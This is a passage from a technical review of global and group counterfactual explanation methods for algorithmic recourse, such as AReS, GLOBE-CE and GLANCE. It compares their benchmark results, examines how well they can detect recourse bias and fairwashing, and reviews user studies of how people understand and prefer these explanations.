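|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Counterfactual explanation trees | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Group-CF | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| GLOBE-CE, one direction | 13 | 0 | 2 |
| GLOBE-CE, several directions | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 1 | 30 |

GLANCE performed worse in only one comparison, and the difference was small. On HELOC with the neural network, GLOBE-CE covered 99.96% of people at an average cost of 11.07, while GLANCE covered 99.94% at 11.24.

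In the 30 undecided comparisons, the competitor usually had a lower average cost but covered fewer people. Many of these competitors covered so few people that their low cost means little because, as explained earlier, people close to the decision boundary need only small changes to get a different prediction. In other cases, the competitor's result is arguably better.

| Data and classifier | Competitor | GLANCE |
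|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | Fast AReS: 9% at 1.1 | 100% at 1.6 |
| Adult, neural network | Fast AReS: 12% at 1.0 | 100% at 4.6 |
| COMPAS, neural network | Explanation trees: 64% at 1.0 | 100% at 2.3 |
| Default Credit, boosted trees | Group-CF: 95% at 1.4 | 98% at 3.7 |
| Adult, boosted trees | Group-CF: 97% at 1.4 | 99.9% at 4.9 |

In the last row, GLANCE covers another 3% of people at about three and a half times the average cost, because it prioritizes coverage over cost. Relaxing that priority slightly can lower the average cost a lot. In a separate test on Adult with the neural network, Kavouras and colleagues let GLANCE stop just short of full coverage. It then covered 99.96% of people at an average cost of 1.7, compared with 4.6 in the main test.

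A method can also reach high coverage by recommending very large changes. On HELOC with boosted trees, GLANCE covered 98.9% of people with changes averaging 20 units, equivalent to moving two features across their entire ranges. Ley and colleagues had treated anything above 10 units as infeasible. By that standard, many of the people GLANCE covered would probably count as having no recourse.

GLANCE's wins over GLOBE-CE depend partly on how Kavouras and colleagues imposed the limit of four actions. They allowed the one-direction version of GLOBE-CE four distances along its direction. On HELOC with boosted trees, the limit only reduced coverage from 30% to 28%, but it raised the average cost from 2.1 to 32.7. The four distances were probably badly placed, since most people who need to move about 2 units shouldn't have to move more than 30. The version with several directions could use four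 directions with two distances each, which is eight actions by GLANCE's way of counting. Even with this more generous limit, its average cost on the same data was 128.

The total number of wins increased from 39 in the 2024 version of the paper to 41. Both extra wins come from revised costs for GLOBE-CE, which rose from 0.75 to 2.27 on German Credit with logistic regression and from 12.5 to 32.7 on HELOC with boosted trees.

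GLANCE's most convincing advantage is its consistency. Its coverage was stable across the five splits in all 15 combinations of dataset and classifier, and its cost was stable in 14. It typically finished within five minutes, while GLOBE-CE took seconds, Group-CF up to about an hour, and the explanation trees up to nearly five hours. Kavouras and colleagues wrote their own version of Group-CF because they found the original instructions ambiguous, so its results may differ from those of its designers' version.

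### Why AReS scored 99%, 51% and 55%

Rawal and Lakkaraju reported a recourse accuracy of 99.37% for AReS on COMPAS with a neural network. The two later tests used the same dataset and type of classifier, but much of the rest of the set-up differed.

| | AReS paper | GLOBE-CE paper | GLANCE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | AReS | AReS and Fast AReS | Fast AReS |
| Share of affected people helped | 99.37% | 51% and 64% | 55% |
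| Rules allowed | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Defendants in the data | 7,214 | 6,172 | 6,172 |
| Data split | Half for the classifier, half for the rules | 80% for both | Five 80:20 splits |

The metric probably explains little of the difference. Recourse accuracy, coverage and effectiveness are names for the same measure here. If Rawal and Lakkaraju had in practice excluded people to whom no rule applied, their figure would be too high. But they tuned AReS to make its rules apply to at least 95% of people, so this could account for only a few percentage points.

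The number of rules can't explain the drop from 99% to 51%, because both tests allowed 20. It probably does matter in the GLANCE test, where Fast AReS had only four rules. With logistic regression on HELOC, Fast AReS covered 9% of people in that test and 92% in the GLOBE-CE paper.

The data split is also unlikely to have caused the first drop. Rawal and Lakkaraju built the rules from data kept separate from the classifier's training data, while Ley and colleagues used the same data for the rules and the classifier. But both teams scored the rules on the same people used to build them, so neither figure measures how well the rules would work for new people.

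Search time is a more plausible explanation, because AReS needs a low apriori threshold, and therefore a slow search, to perform well. Rawal and Lakkaraju set the threshold at 1%. In their speed tests, Ley and colleagues ran the original AReS with thresholds of about 17% to 39% on German Credit and about 30% on HELOC. They found that AReS could improve if run for several hours, and that with enough time their version gave results similar to those in the original paper. On COMPAS, it ran for only 101 seconds.

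However, a longer search would probably not have reached 99% with Ley and colleagues' network. Even GLOBE-CE with three directions covered only 70% of people, and after extensive trials Ley and colleagues concluded that the rest had no recourse within the 10-unit limit. Kavouras and colleagues trained a different network on the same data, and GLOBE-CE covered everyone at an average cost of only 1.1 when it could use any number of actions. Two networks trained on the same dataset can therefore differ greatly in how much recourse they offer. The AReS paper used yet another network, which had three layers instead of Ley and colleagues' five.

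The drop from 99% to 51% was therefore probably caused mainly by a less thorough search and a classifier whose decisions were harder to change. GLANCE covered everyone on the same classifiers, so the 55% has a different cause, most likely the limit of four rules. Separating these causes would require a test that keeps one network fixed and changes the threshold and the number of rules one at a time.

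In the CEL benchmark, AReS had a validity of only 17% on Adult. This is in line with the GLANCE paper, where Fast AReS covered between 6% and 12% of people on Adult. CEL doesn't include COMPAS, so it doesn't add a fourth score for that dataset.

### Local, group and global methods in CEL

CEL, published in July 2026, is the first of these benchmarks to test all three kinds of method under one protocol. Furman and colleagues ran 14 methods on 18 datasets: ten local, two global (AReS and GLOBE-CE) and two group (GLANCE and T-CREx). They also ran GLANCE with a single group as a third global method. Every method used the same five data splits, preprocessing and classifiers. On the five datasets where the task is to predict a number instead of a class, CEL compares only two local methods, so its evidence on global methods comes from the other 13.

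| Method | Validity | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Most local methods | Perfect | Fit the data better than group methods |
| GLOBE-CE | Perfect or nearly so | Small changes |
| GLANCE, one group | Perfect or nearly so | Larger changes than AReS |
| AReS | Often low | Changes more features and is the least plausible of the global methods |
| GLANCE, several groups | High | Larger changes than T-CREx |
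| T-CREx | Very low | Closer and more plausible than GLANCE when it succeeds |

These results don't support the general claim by Furman and colleagues that global methods have low validity. In their charts, two of the three global methods change nearly every prediction, and AReS does not. They describe AReS as searching for one fixed change for everybody. If they ran it with that goal, their test would understate what it can do.

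CEL does support the narrower conclusion that sharing one explanation among several cases reduces plausibility more reliably than it reduces validity. Group GLANCE matched the local methods on validity, but its counterfactuals were more often outliers. Furman and colleagues explain that an action which works for the centre of a group can push members at its edges into regions with few real cases. This agrees with the earlier experiments by Wielopolski and colleagues.

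CEL averages the results for logistic regression and neural networks, which may hide how much worse global methods perform when the decision boundary isn't flat. Its main comparison also leaves out boosted trees. GLOBE-CE had its lowest coverage on these models in its own paper (58% on HELOC, compared with 100% for logistic regression).

The results for GLANCE are hard to interpret because two papers describe the method differently. Furman and colleagues say that it moves people in a shared direction by different amounts, while Kavouras and colleagues define its actions as fixed changes, such as adding two years of education. Either the description in CEL is wrong or CEL tested a different method under the same name. The near-perfect validity gives some reason to suspect that the method was different, because varying the amount for each person would make high validity easier to reach, and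 GLANCE with one fixed action did much worse on two of the datasets that Wielopolski and colleagues used.

T-CREx recommends a region, while CEL measures the validity of a single point, so testing T-CREx on CEL requires choosing a point in the region. Choosing the nearest one, on the region's edge, would produce the pattern in CEL's results, where T-CREx's changes are small but seldom work. Choosing an accepted past case from the same region would guarantee success but usually require a larger change. T-CREx's low validity score therefore doesn't show that its regions are wrong.

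Nor does the finding that T-CREx's counterfactuals are closer and more plausible settle much, since it holds only for the few that succeed.

Furman and colleagues use "sparsity" in two senses. They define it as the share of features that change, so a lower figure is better, and they praise DiCE for having the lowest. But when they discuss group methods, they present "higher sparsity" as an advantage.

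The comparison among local methods is less ambiguous, and no method is best on every measure, so the choice depends on which property matters most. DiCE changed the fewest features, while CADEX stayed closest to the original inputs. PPCEF and CCHVAE, which both use a learned model of the data, combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility. Average running times in the charted results ranged from 12 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for the slowest method.

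### Researchers testing their own methods

AReS, GLOBE-CE and GLANCE each did best overall in the paper that introduced them. The results may be right, but researchers know how to tune their own method and may put less work into tuning its competitors.

The AReS paper shows how much a benchmark result can depend on the methods chosen for comparison. Rawal and Lakkaraju had no earlier global method to compare against, so they used local ones. On German Credit with a neural network, AReS changed the prediction for 78% of affected people, compared with 50% for FACE and 10% for a method based on local linear approximations. A complete local search would have done at least as well as AReS, because anyone helped by a shared rule has at least that counterfactual available. The local methods must therefore have missed counterfactuals or worked under stricter requirements, so the gap isn't evidence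 that sharing an explanation improves coverage.

CEL's comparison of local and global methods is more independent, because Furman and colleagues developed none of the four global and group methods. But they list PPCEF as their own earlier research, and CEL scores plausibility with a normalizing flow, which PPCEF also uses in its search. PPCEF's high plausibility score is therefore weaker evidence than the same score would be for a method that doesn't use such a model.

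### No agreed measure of cost

The average costs from these papers can't be combined into one ranking because the papers measure cost differently. Rawal and Lakkaraju used simulated difficulties, while the GLOBE-CE and GLANCE papers count bins and changes of category. CEL rescales numerical features to between 0 and 1 and combines straight-line distance with the number of categories that change. AReS's cost on COMPAS is 2.83 in its own paper and 2.31 in the GLOBE-CE paper, but the units differ, so the lower figure doesn't mean people had less to do.

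Once researchers choose a unit, they can sometimes calculate the smallest possible cost and compare a method against it. Ley and colleagues did this for a linear classifier, where a formula gives the exact minimum, and GLOBE-CE came close. For other classifiers, they suggest using the summed costs of local counterfactuals as a reference point, without treating those counterfactuals as a readable summary. If the local search were exact, the difference would be the added cost of using a shared explanation. That difference would still be measured in the researchers' chosen unit, and these datasets don't record how hard people find it to change jobs, pay off a loan or earn a degree.

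## Can a global summary show that a classifier is biased?

A classifier can disadvantage a group by accepting its members less often, or by leaving its rejected members further from acceptance than those of other groups. The second problem is a recourse bias, and it doesn't require intent to discriminate. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces it to where the decision boundary lies relative to groups with different feature distributions.

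Either problem can occur without the other. In the earlier promotion example, the two racial groups have different mean costs, but their acceptance rates are equal if the company employs the same number of people from each.

### Harsher rules for women, higher costs for men

Ley and colleagues built a small decision tree to show that a classifier's rules and its recourse costs can disfavour different groups. Obtaining each missing item has a recourse cost of 1.

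| Rejected applicants | What they lack | Cost | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | Healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | Job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | Healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The recourse bias is against men, whose average recourse cost is 1.9, compared with 1.2 for women. The rules are harsher for women, because only women need savings, but most rejected women lack only healthcare, which keeps their average low. A reader who saw the rules without the percentages would probably conclude that the bias is against women.

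These averages leave out everyone the tree accepts. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) argues that equal costs among rejected people can hide unequal acceptance rates. It proposes averaging over the whole group and counting the cost for accepted people as zero, which equals the average cost among rejected people multiplied by the rejection rate. If the tree rejected 60% of women and 30% of men, the result would be 0.72 for women and 0.57 for men, so women would be worse off. This measures a group's total burden well, but an auditor would still want the rejection rate and the average cost separately, since a lender might fix them in different ways.

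### How an inaccurate summary misleads

Ley and colleagues argue that a summary is reliable evidence about recourse bias only if it has the highest possible coverage and the lowest possible cost. The argument has four steps:

1. A recourse bias is a difference between the minimum costs of two groups.
2. A summary gives the costs of the changes it recommends, which may exceed the minimum by more in one group than in the other.
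3. The average cost leaves out people the summary doesn't cover, and they may be the people who need the largest changes.
4. The difference in a summary can therefore be larger or smaller than the real one, or point the other way.

The lender from the earlier examples can illustrate each error. It accepts anyone with an income or savings score of at least 6. Scores are again written as (income, savings).

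| Error | Rejected women | Rejected men | Summary | Average cost in summary: women, men | True minimum: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess cost creates a false bias | All (5, 1) | All (1, 5) | Everyone raises income to 6 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Excess cost hides a bias | All (1, 5) | All (1, 1) | Everyone raises income to 6 | 5, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Low coverage creates a false bias | Half (5, 1), half (2, 2) | Half (5, 1), half (2, 2) | Women with an income of 5 add 1; men with an income of 2 add 4 | 1, 4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
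| Low coverage hides a bias | All (5, 1) | Half (5, 1), half (2, 2) | Everyone adds 1 to income | 1, 1 | 1, 2.5 |

Reporting coverage separately for each group would show only the last error, where the summary works for all of the women but half of the men. In the first two rows, the summary is misleading even though it covers everyone.

Ley and colleagues recommend drawing the same random directions for both groups, so that neither gets better ones by chance, and testing each group's best direction on the other. In the first row, these checks would show that raising income is easier for women and raising savings is easier for men, which suggests different routes to acceptance rather than a bias.

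Giving many people the same change usually raises the cost of recourse, so an auditor measuring recourse bias should average the costs of exact local counterfactuals within each group, if an exact search is feasible. The global summary is more useful for describing which changes account for the difference between the groups. If only the summary is available, that difference is evidence of bias only if it is larger than the likely error in the costs.

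Rawal and Lakkaraju similarly warn that errors in AReS can suggest a bias that doesn't exist or hide a real one, especially in subgroups with little data. They recommend using AReS to decide where to investigate further, not as proof that a classifier is unfair.

### Can people find the bias?

Two papers tested whether people could recognise a recourse bias from a global summary. Rawal and Lakkaraju compared AReS with local counterfactuals averaged within each racial group, first with 21 participants and then with 36 more. Ley and colleagues compared GLOBE-CE with AReS. Participants said whether they saw a bias and, if so, described it. The counts given below for the AReS study were calculated from its percentages.

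| Classifier | Explanations compared | Said there was a bias | Described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of rules | AReS, averaged local | 9 of 10, 2 of 10 | 7 of 10, 0 of 10 |
| Neural network | AReS, averaged local | 8 of 9, 4 of 9 | 5 of 9, 1 of 9 |
| Logistic regression | AReS, averaged local | 8 of 9, 8 of 9 | 6 of 9, 4 of 9 |
| Decision tree | GLOBE-CE, AReS | 7 of 8, 7 of 8 | 7 of 8, 0 of 8 |
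| Linear support vector machine | GLOBE-CE, AReS | 5 of 8, 1 of 8 | 4 of 8, 0 of 8 |

The first result favours AReS because of how the researchers set up the test. The bail classifier was itself a set of AReS-style rules, which required people who were not Caucasian to change two features and Caucasians to change one. AReS recovered these rules exactly. Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge that averaging the local counterfactuals produced incorrect and misleading summaries. The test therefore compared a perfect summary with a wrong one, and 80% of the people who saw the wrong one said it was hard to tell whether there was bias.

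The results for logistic regression support this reading. The local method approximates the classifier with linear models, which should work well when the classifier is linear, as logistic regression is. In that case, averaged local counterfactuals revealed the bias as often as AReS did. Their disadvantage in the other tests may have come more from poor approximations than from being local.

The decision tree in the GLOBE-CE study had harsher rules for women and higher costs for men. Both groups of participants saw the same rules, but only the GLOBE-CE group saw the cost of each rule and the share of people it applied to. Seven of the eight people in the AReS group said there was a bias, but none of them described it correctly. The result shows how much readers need those two numbers, which anyone could add to an AReS summary, but it is only weak evidence about which algorithm finds better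 rules.

The last test did depend on the algorithms. Ley and colleagues added an artificial "foreign worker" group to the home equity data and made recourse harder for it. They used the linear classifier on which GLOBE-CE's recourse costs came close to the true minimum. Its flat boundary suits GLOBE-CE particularly well because the same direction is best for everyone.

All of these groups were small. The GLOBE-CE study started with 24 people, but seven failed a comprehension question and the researchers equalised the groups, leaving 16. If the explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four correct descriptions to none would occur about 8% of the time. For the neural network in the AReS study, the corresponding probability is about 13% for both detection and description. The seven-to-none results are much harder to attribute to chance.

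Every classifier in these tests was biased, so someone who always answered "yes" would have had a perfect detection score. The studies therefore don't show how often a summary leads people to see bias in a fair classifier. Participants' correct descriptions of the bias are better evidence because they are harder to guess. The participants in the GLOBE-CE study had a background in AI and machine learning, and a loan manager or regulator might find the charts harder to read.

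### Searching for biased subgroups

A summary that compares all men with all women can miss a bias within a subgroup, such as one occupation. FACTS searches for such cases automatically. It defines subgroups by combinations of features common among rejected people of both sexes, and it takes possible actions from combinations common among accepted people. It then tests the same actions on the men and women in each subgroup.

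Everyone in a subgroup starts with the same values for the features an action changes, so the action has the same cost for all of them. A poor cost estimate therefore affects both sexes equally. Kavouras and colleagues also define two measures that don't use costs. One compares the shares of men and women who can succeed, and the other compares the number of actions that work for at least a chosen share of each sex.

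In a test of FACTS on the Adult income data with logistic regression, three subgroups each ranked as the most biased on one measure but much lower, or even as fair, on others.

| Rejected people | Why the subgroup ranked first | Result on another measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never-married white people aged 41–50, living outside a family | One action works for 70% of the women, and none does for the men | The shares who can succeed differ by 11 points |
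| Married white clerks working full time in private firms | Six more actions work for at least 70% of the men than of the women | The shares who can succeed are almost identical |
| Salespeople aged 41–50 | One action works for at least 30% of the men, and none does for the women | Fair at a threshold of 70%, which no action reaches for either sex |

Kavouras and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures capture different kinds of difficulty. They are right, but it also means an auditor can get nearly any verdict by choosing the measure and threshold after seeing the results.

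The first subgroup shows how sensitive a score can be to the threshold. FACTS gives it an infinite unfairness score because getting married would change the prediction for 70.49% of the women, while no action reaches 70% for the men. The 70.49% matches 43 women out of 61. With 42, the share would have been 68.9%, and the subgroup would have counted as fair. Some of the rankings also include more than 10,000 subgroups, so a few large differences probably arise by chance. An auditor should check the highest-ranked subgroups on new data before accusing anyone of discrimination.

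*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the data to determine the subgroups. Like FACE, the method links existing cases in a graph, but only where the change between them is small and permitted. For example, a link can't lower a person's age. Each separate part of the graph becomes a subgroup, whose members can't reach counterfactuals in the other parts. The method then measures how many counterfactuals a group needs, and how large the changes must be, to reach a given level of coverage.

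With boosted trees on the Adult dataset, it took at least nine counterfactuals to cover all the rejected women and 12 to cover all the men. The largest change anyone had to make depended on how many people the summary covered.

| Coverage | Largest change, women | Largest change, men |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.40 |

The sexes differ noticeably only when the summary includes the people who are hardest to help. Even that difference is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives the lowest cost of full coverage as 0.93 for women and 1.04 for men.

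Fragkathoulas and colleagues also found that Black women and Black men had the highest burden among the subgroups of their sex. But these subgroups also had the most rejected people, and both the largest change and the number of counterfactuals tend to rise with group size. Comparing average changes, or random samples of equal size, would give stronger evidence. The audit also left out people with no feasible counterfactual, who may be the most disadvantaged.

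The same paper raises another problem for audits based on AReS and GLOBE-CE. When the researchers placed the two methods' counterfactuals in the graph and enforced every constraint, no more than half were reachable on any of seven datasets. On Adult, 16% of AReS's counterfactuals and 0.24% of GLOBE-CE's were reachable. FACEGroup scored 100%, but it picks its counterfactuals from that graph. If one group's lowest-cost counterfactuals require impossible changes, a summary that ignores this will understate the group's burden.

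*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes another proposed comparison, which measures only the extra effort each group needs when counterfactuals have to be plausible and sparse. Another proposal is that recourse should guide people towards accepted members of their own group.

### Making the explanations fair

Some methods try to equalise the explanations instead of measuring how unequal they are. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) proposed an early method that computes counterfactuals that don't differ significantly between protected groups. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a program that builds a list of up to five actions. The program tries changes and receives a score, which rises when more people succeed and falls when the groups' success rates differ.

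They tested several goals. Under the individual goal, people choose whichever action suits them, and success rates should be equal across groups. Under the group goal, each group must have the same number of actions that work for at least 60% of its members. A hybrid goal combines the two. Across three datasets covering income, criminal justice and Alzheimer's disease, the groups' success rates differed by 0 to 11.1 percentage points.

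A smaller difference in success rates can come with worse results for both groups. On the full Alzheimer's data, the two groups had success rates of 87% and 83% under the individual goal, but 61.6% and 61.1% under the group goal. DiCE, which has no fairness objective, succeeded for everyone on the Alzheimer's and Adult data, so its success rates did not differ between groups. It did this by giving people their own counterfactuals, which suggests that the fairness objective matters mainly when people have to share a short list.

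Explanations designed to treat groups equally aren't evidence that the classifier is fair. A biased lender could publish five actions that work equally well for men and women and leave out a much easier one that works only for men. Using explanations to make a biased model look fair is called fairwashing. To avoid it, Ezzeddine and colleagues first trained their classifiers to keep the differences in acceptance and error rates between groups below 10 percentage points. This limits unequal predictions but doesn't guarantee that both groups can reverse a rejection with equal effort.

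### Explanations that hide a bias

A developer can also build the deception into the classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows how to train a model so that a small alteration to an input leads the search to a much closer counterfactual. An auditor who tests unaltered inputs finds counterfactuals at similar distances for every group, while a favoured subgroup can use the alteration to get easier recourse. In experiments on loan and violent crime data, the alteration made counterfactuals up to 20 times closer for some subgroups.

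The attack exploits searches that give very different results after a slight change in the starting point. GLOBE-CE might avoid part of this problem because it tests many distances along a shared direction. But if easy counterfactuals exist only for altered inputs, a summary built from unaltered ones could miss them too. Ley and colleagues leave this kind of sensitivity to future work, and it appears that no one has tested whether the attack would work against a global summary.

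A provider can hide a bias without specially training the classifier. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that when several valid counterfactuals exist, a provider can often choose one that avoids a sensitive feature. A provider can also be selective with a global summary. In the second row of the lender table, women need 1 point of savings and men need 5 points of either score. If the lender published only the advice to raise income to 6, it could truthfully report 100% coverage and a cost of 5 for both groups.

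An auditor who can query the classifier could expose fairwashing by searching independently for each group's lowest-cost changes. Methods such as T-CREx use a simpler model to imitate the classifier, so the auditor can also check whether the imitation is equally accurate for each group. A large difference may indicate fairwashing, but any imperfect imitation will fit some groups better than others. No known check rules out fairwashing completely.

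## Which explanations do people understand and prefer?

Researchers can test whether people understand a summary by giving them a task, such as predicting the classifier's next decision, and counting the correct answers. Counting the summary's actions or measuring its changes doesn't test this. Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier, but it doesn't measure understanding either.

How well people understand an explanation and how much they like it can differ a lot. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people who saw counterfactual explanations reported satisfaction 0.76 standard deviations higher, and trust 0.88 higher, than people who saw causal ones. But in three experiments in a doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), counterfactuals improved understanding only slightly more than causal explanations did.

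### Group counterfactuals against single ones

Warren and colleagues expected group counterfactuals to help because psychologists had found that people prefer broad explanations, such as a diagnosis that accounts for three symptoms rather than just one. They ran the first user test of the idea in 2023. Warren, Delaney and colleagues published a conference version, *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually*, in 2024.

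The 207 participants in the 2023 test came from an online panel. In a training phase, they read about 40 people, guessed whether each earned over $50,000, and then saw the classifier's prediction with a counterfactual. In a test phase, they made the same guess about 40 new people without feedback.

The training cases formed eight sets of five similar people, and participants saw one of three versions:

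- **Single (68 participants):** each case had its own counterfactual.
- **Group (70):** all five cases in a set had the same target values, so there were eight different pairs of target values instead of as many as 40.
- **Group with hint (69):** participants saw the same shared counterfactuals, plus a note that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics.

Every counterfactual changed exactly two features. The last two columns below give the difference from the single version, in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages.

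| Measure | Single | Group | Group with hint | Effect of group | Effect of group with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions in the test phase | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% | +0.24 | +0.16 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 | −0.05 | +0.21 |
| Satisfaction (total of 8 ratings) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 | −0.13 | +0.28 |
| Trust (total of 8 ratings) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | +0.08 | +0.29 |

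When counterfactuals shared target values, people gave about one more correct answer in 40 but were no more confident or satisfied. People who saw the hint had better impressions but did not make better predictions. The largest difference in the table, 0.39 standard deviations in satisfaction, is between two groups that saw identical counterfactuals and differed only in the hint.

All of these effects are small. With about 70 people per version, each figure in the last two columns has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so all are compatible with no effect. The study was large enough to reliably detect a medium-sized effect, but not a small one.

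Warren and colleagues compared the versions and found no significant difference on any measure. The test result printed for satisfaction repeats the one for confidence, but the satisfaction averages imply a p-value of about 0.06. They still conclude that group counterfactuals produce "modest but definite improvements" in understanding, based on tests for a rising trend from single counterfactuals to groups to groups with a hint.

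That is weak support, because only the trust averages follow this order. The trend tests also rank the versions separately on each question, even though the same people answered every question. A few unusually trusting people given one version could raise its score on all eight trust questions, making a chance difference look like a consistent pattern.

The clearest result is that overall accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.9% between the two phases. The gain was 1.9 points with single counterfactuals, 4.9 with group ones and 3.4 with the hint, but the differences between these gains were not significant either. Nobody trained without explanations, so participants may have improved simply by seeing the correct answers.

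The test may have made it hard for group counterfactuals to show a benefit. Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, which left little room to improve. The cases also appeared in random order, so similar people were usually scattered among the others, whereas a farmer would often see several similar cows together. Warren and colleagues found that training accuracy tended to be higher for sets whose members appeared closer together, and they recommend showing grouped cases one after another. This advice is sensible, but the correlations come from only eight sets, and the correlation for single counterfactuals (−0.43) was slightly stronger than the one for group counterfactuals without the hint (−0.38).

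### Three actions or hundreds?

Kavouras and colleagues tested preferences for whole summaries. Their 55 participants, mainly PhD students and machine-learning researchers, came from six countries. Participants first ranked three kinds of summary, and the researchers scored the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for higher places.

| Summary | Number of actions | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
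| GLANCE | 3 | 473 |
| GLOBE-CE, full output | 58 to 526 | 277 |
| GLOBE-CE, limited | 3 | 241 |

GLOBE-CE's full output had better coverage and a lower average cost than GLANCE's three actions. Kavouras and colleagues therefore conclude that participants favoured shorter lists.

However, the limited version of GLOBE-CE (last row) was as short as GLANCE's summary but scored lower than a list of up to 526 actions. Limiting GLOBE-CE can sharply reduce its coverage and raise its cost, and participants apparently disliked low coverage and high cost slightly more than length. The top two summaries differ in method, length, coverage and cost, so we can't tell from the scores how much length alone mattered.

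Participants then chose between pairs of methods without knowing their names. Everyone preferred GLANCE to methods whose coverage was below the 80% minimum. When neither method dominated the other, participants chose GLANCE 71.5% of the time. They also chose it 74.5% of the time when a competitor formally dominated it, explaining that GLANCE's results varied less.

In the published benchmark, a competitor dominated GLANCE only once, by the tiny margin on HELOC described earlier. In that comparison, the standard deviation of cost across data splits was 1.4 for GLANCE and 8.6 for the competitor. If participants saw this case, they gave up almost nothing to get a much more predictable method. A developer choosing software should probably make the same choice, but a rejected applicant gets one list from one trained classifier and has little reason to care how the method performs on other splits.

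More than half of the participants prioritized coverage, and some found cost hard to interpret without knowing the domain. Kavouras and colleagues say the study confirms that GLANCE's explanations are more interpretable, but the reported results are all rankings and choices, and none measures what participants understood. A summary that people prefer can still mislead them. For example, "Raise income by 5" is short and works for A, B and C, but a reader might well conclude that the lender ignores savings.

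### Do distance measures match what people accept?

Benchmarks assume that people prefer small changes, with size measured in the researchers' units. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with invented loan applications that had five features: income, credit score, employment, education and loan amount. They measured a change by

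Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

where wᵢ is the difficulty of changing feature i. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary proximity, which for numerical features is the same measure as counting equal-width bins.

In a pilot study, 20 online workers each chose between two counterfactuals in 20 scenarios. One was closer by ordinary proximity, and the other was closer under weights the researchers had picked. Participants chose the ordinarily closer option about 64% of the time, so the weights predicted their choices worse than chance. Sparsity predicted choices slightly better than ordinary proximity, at about 69%.

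The participants' comments suggested why. One would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less, which the weights treated as the harder change. Two others put loan amount at the same end of their rankings, but one put credit score next to it and the other put it at the opposite end.

The main study tested three hypotheses with 41 people, recruited mostly through a university and personal contacts. In a first interview, each person made 25 choices. Choudhury and colleagues estimated each person's weights from these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which Rawal and Lakkaraju had tried only in simulation. They then used those weights in a second interview.

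| Hypothesis | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the smallest change according to their own weights | 15 choices against the option with better ordinary proximity | They chose the personally weighted option 80.2% of the time |
| People reject changes beyond a personal limit | 9 scenarios in which the interviewer made a change larger step by step | Most features had clear limits, which varied from person to person |
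| People prefer round numbers | 10 choices between exact and rounded versions of a change | They chose the rounded version 50.6% of the time |

The evidence supports the first two hypotheses but not the third. One participant rejected any target credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another ruled out a pay rise of more than 20%, which would have meant changing jobs.

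Choudhury and colleagues combined the two supported hypotheses into a model of how people choose. It removes every option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the one with the lowest personally weighted change. The model correctly predicted 27 of 32 choices, or 84%. The researchers warn that this may partly reflect overfitting, because they derived the model from the same interviews. With only 32 choices, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 68% to 93%.

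Those 32 choices came from 369 scenarios. In the other 337, by the researchers' classification, the participant found at most one of the two options acceptable, so the weights could not affect the choice. Personal limits may matter more than small differences in distance, at least for choices like these. However, all the participants were imagining a rejection, and real applicants might accept more when they need the money.

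The problem extends beyond loans. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared standard measures with people's ratings on three datasets. The correlations were generally weak and depended strongly on the dataset.

### One action for people with different costs

A method that prescribes one action for a whole population has to weight possible changes the same way for everyone, and the interviews suggest that no single set of weights fits well. In the first interviews, Choudhury and colleagues based the shared weights on pilot participants' rankings instead of the researchers' own guesses. Most people's choices still matched those weights only 40% to 60% of the time.

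Suppose E, F and G are three more applicants to the lender in the earlier examples, each scoring 2 for both income and savings. Each could get accepted by adding 4 points to either score, but they differ in which changes they find hard.

| Applicant | Personal cost per point: income, savings | Most income they could add | Cost of +4 income | Cost of +4 savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1, 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
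| F | 2, 1 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| G | 1, 2 | 3 | Impossible | 8 |

By the usual measures, either action alone has 100% coverage and an average cost of 4. Offering both only makes the summary longer, so the second action would count as a disadvantage in a benchmark. With personal costs, "+4 income" helps only E and F, at an average cost of 6. "+4 savings" helps all three at an average cost of 6.67, and offering both actions lowers that to 5.33.

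A second action can therefore be valuable even when it doesn't increase coverage as measured with the classifier. The two actions also tie on the usual metrics, so those metrics can't show which would be better on its own.

Fixed actions make personal limits more of a problem. A needs only 1 more point of income, but a fixed action of 5 points might exceed A's limit. A shared direction would avoid that, but if it changed only income, F would still have to raise income even though raising savings is easier.

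Interviewing every rejected applicant for an hour to learn their weights would be impractical. Limits are easier to collect because applicants can state them, and Choudhury and colleagues suggest treating them as hard constraints. User input may also improve understanding. In a game-based study, *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), counterfactuals based on users' feedback improved task performance, comprehension and satisfaction.

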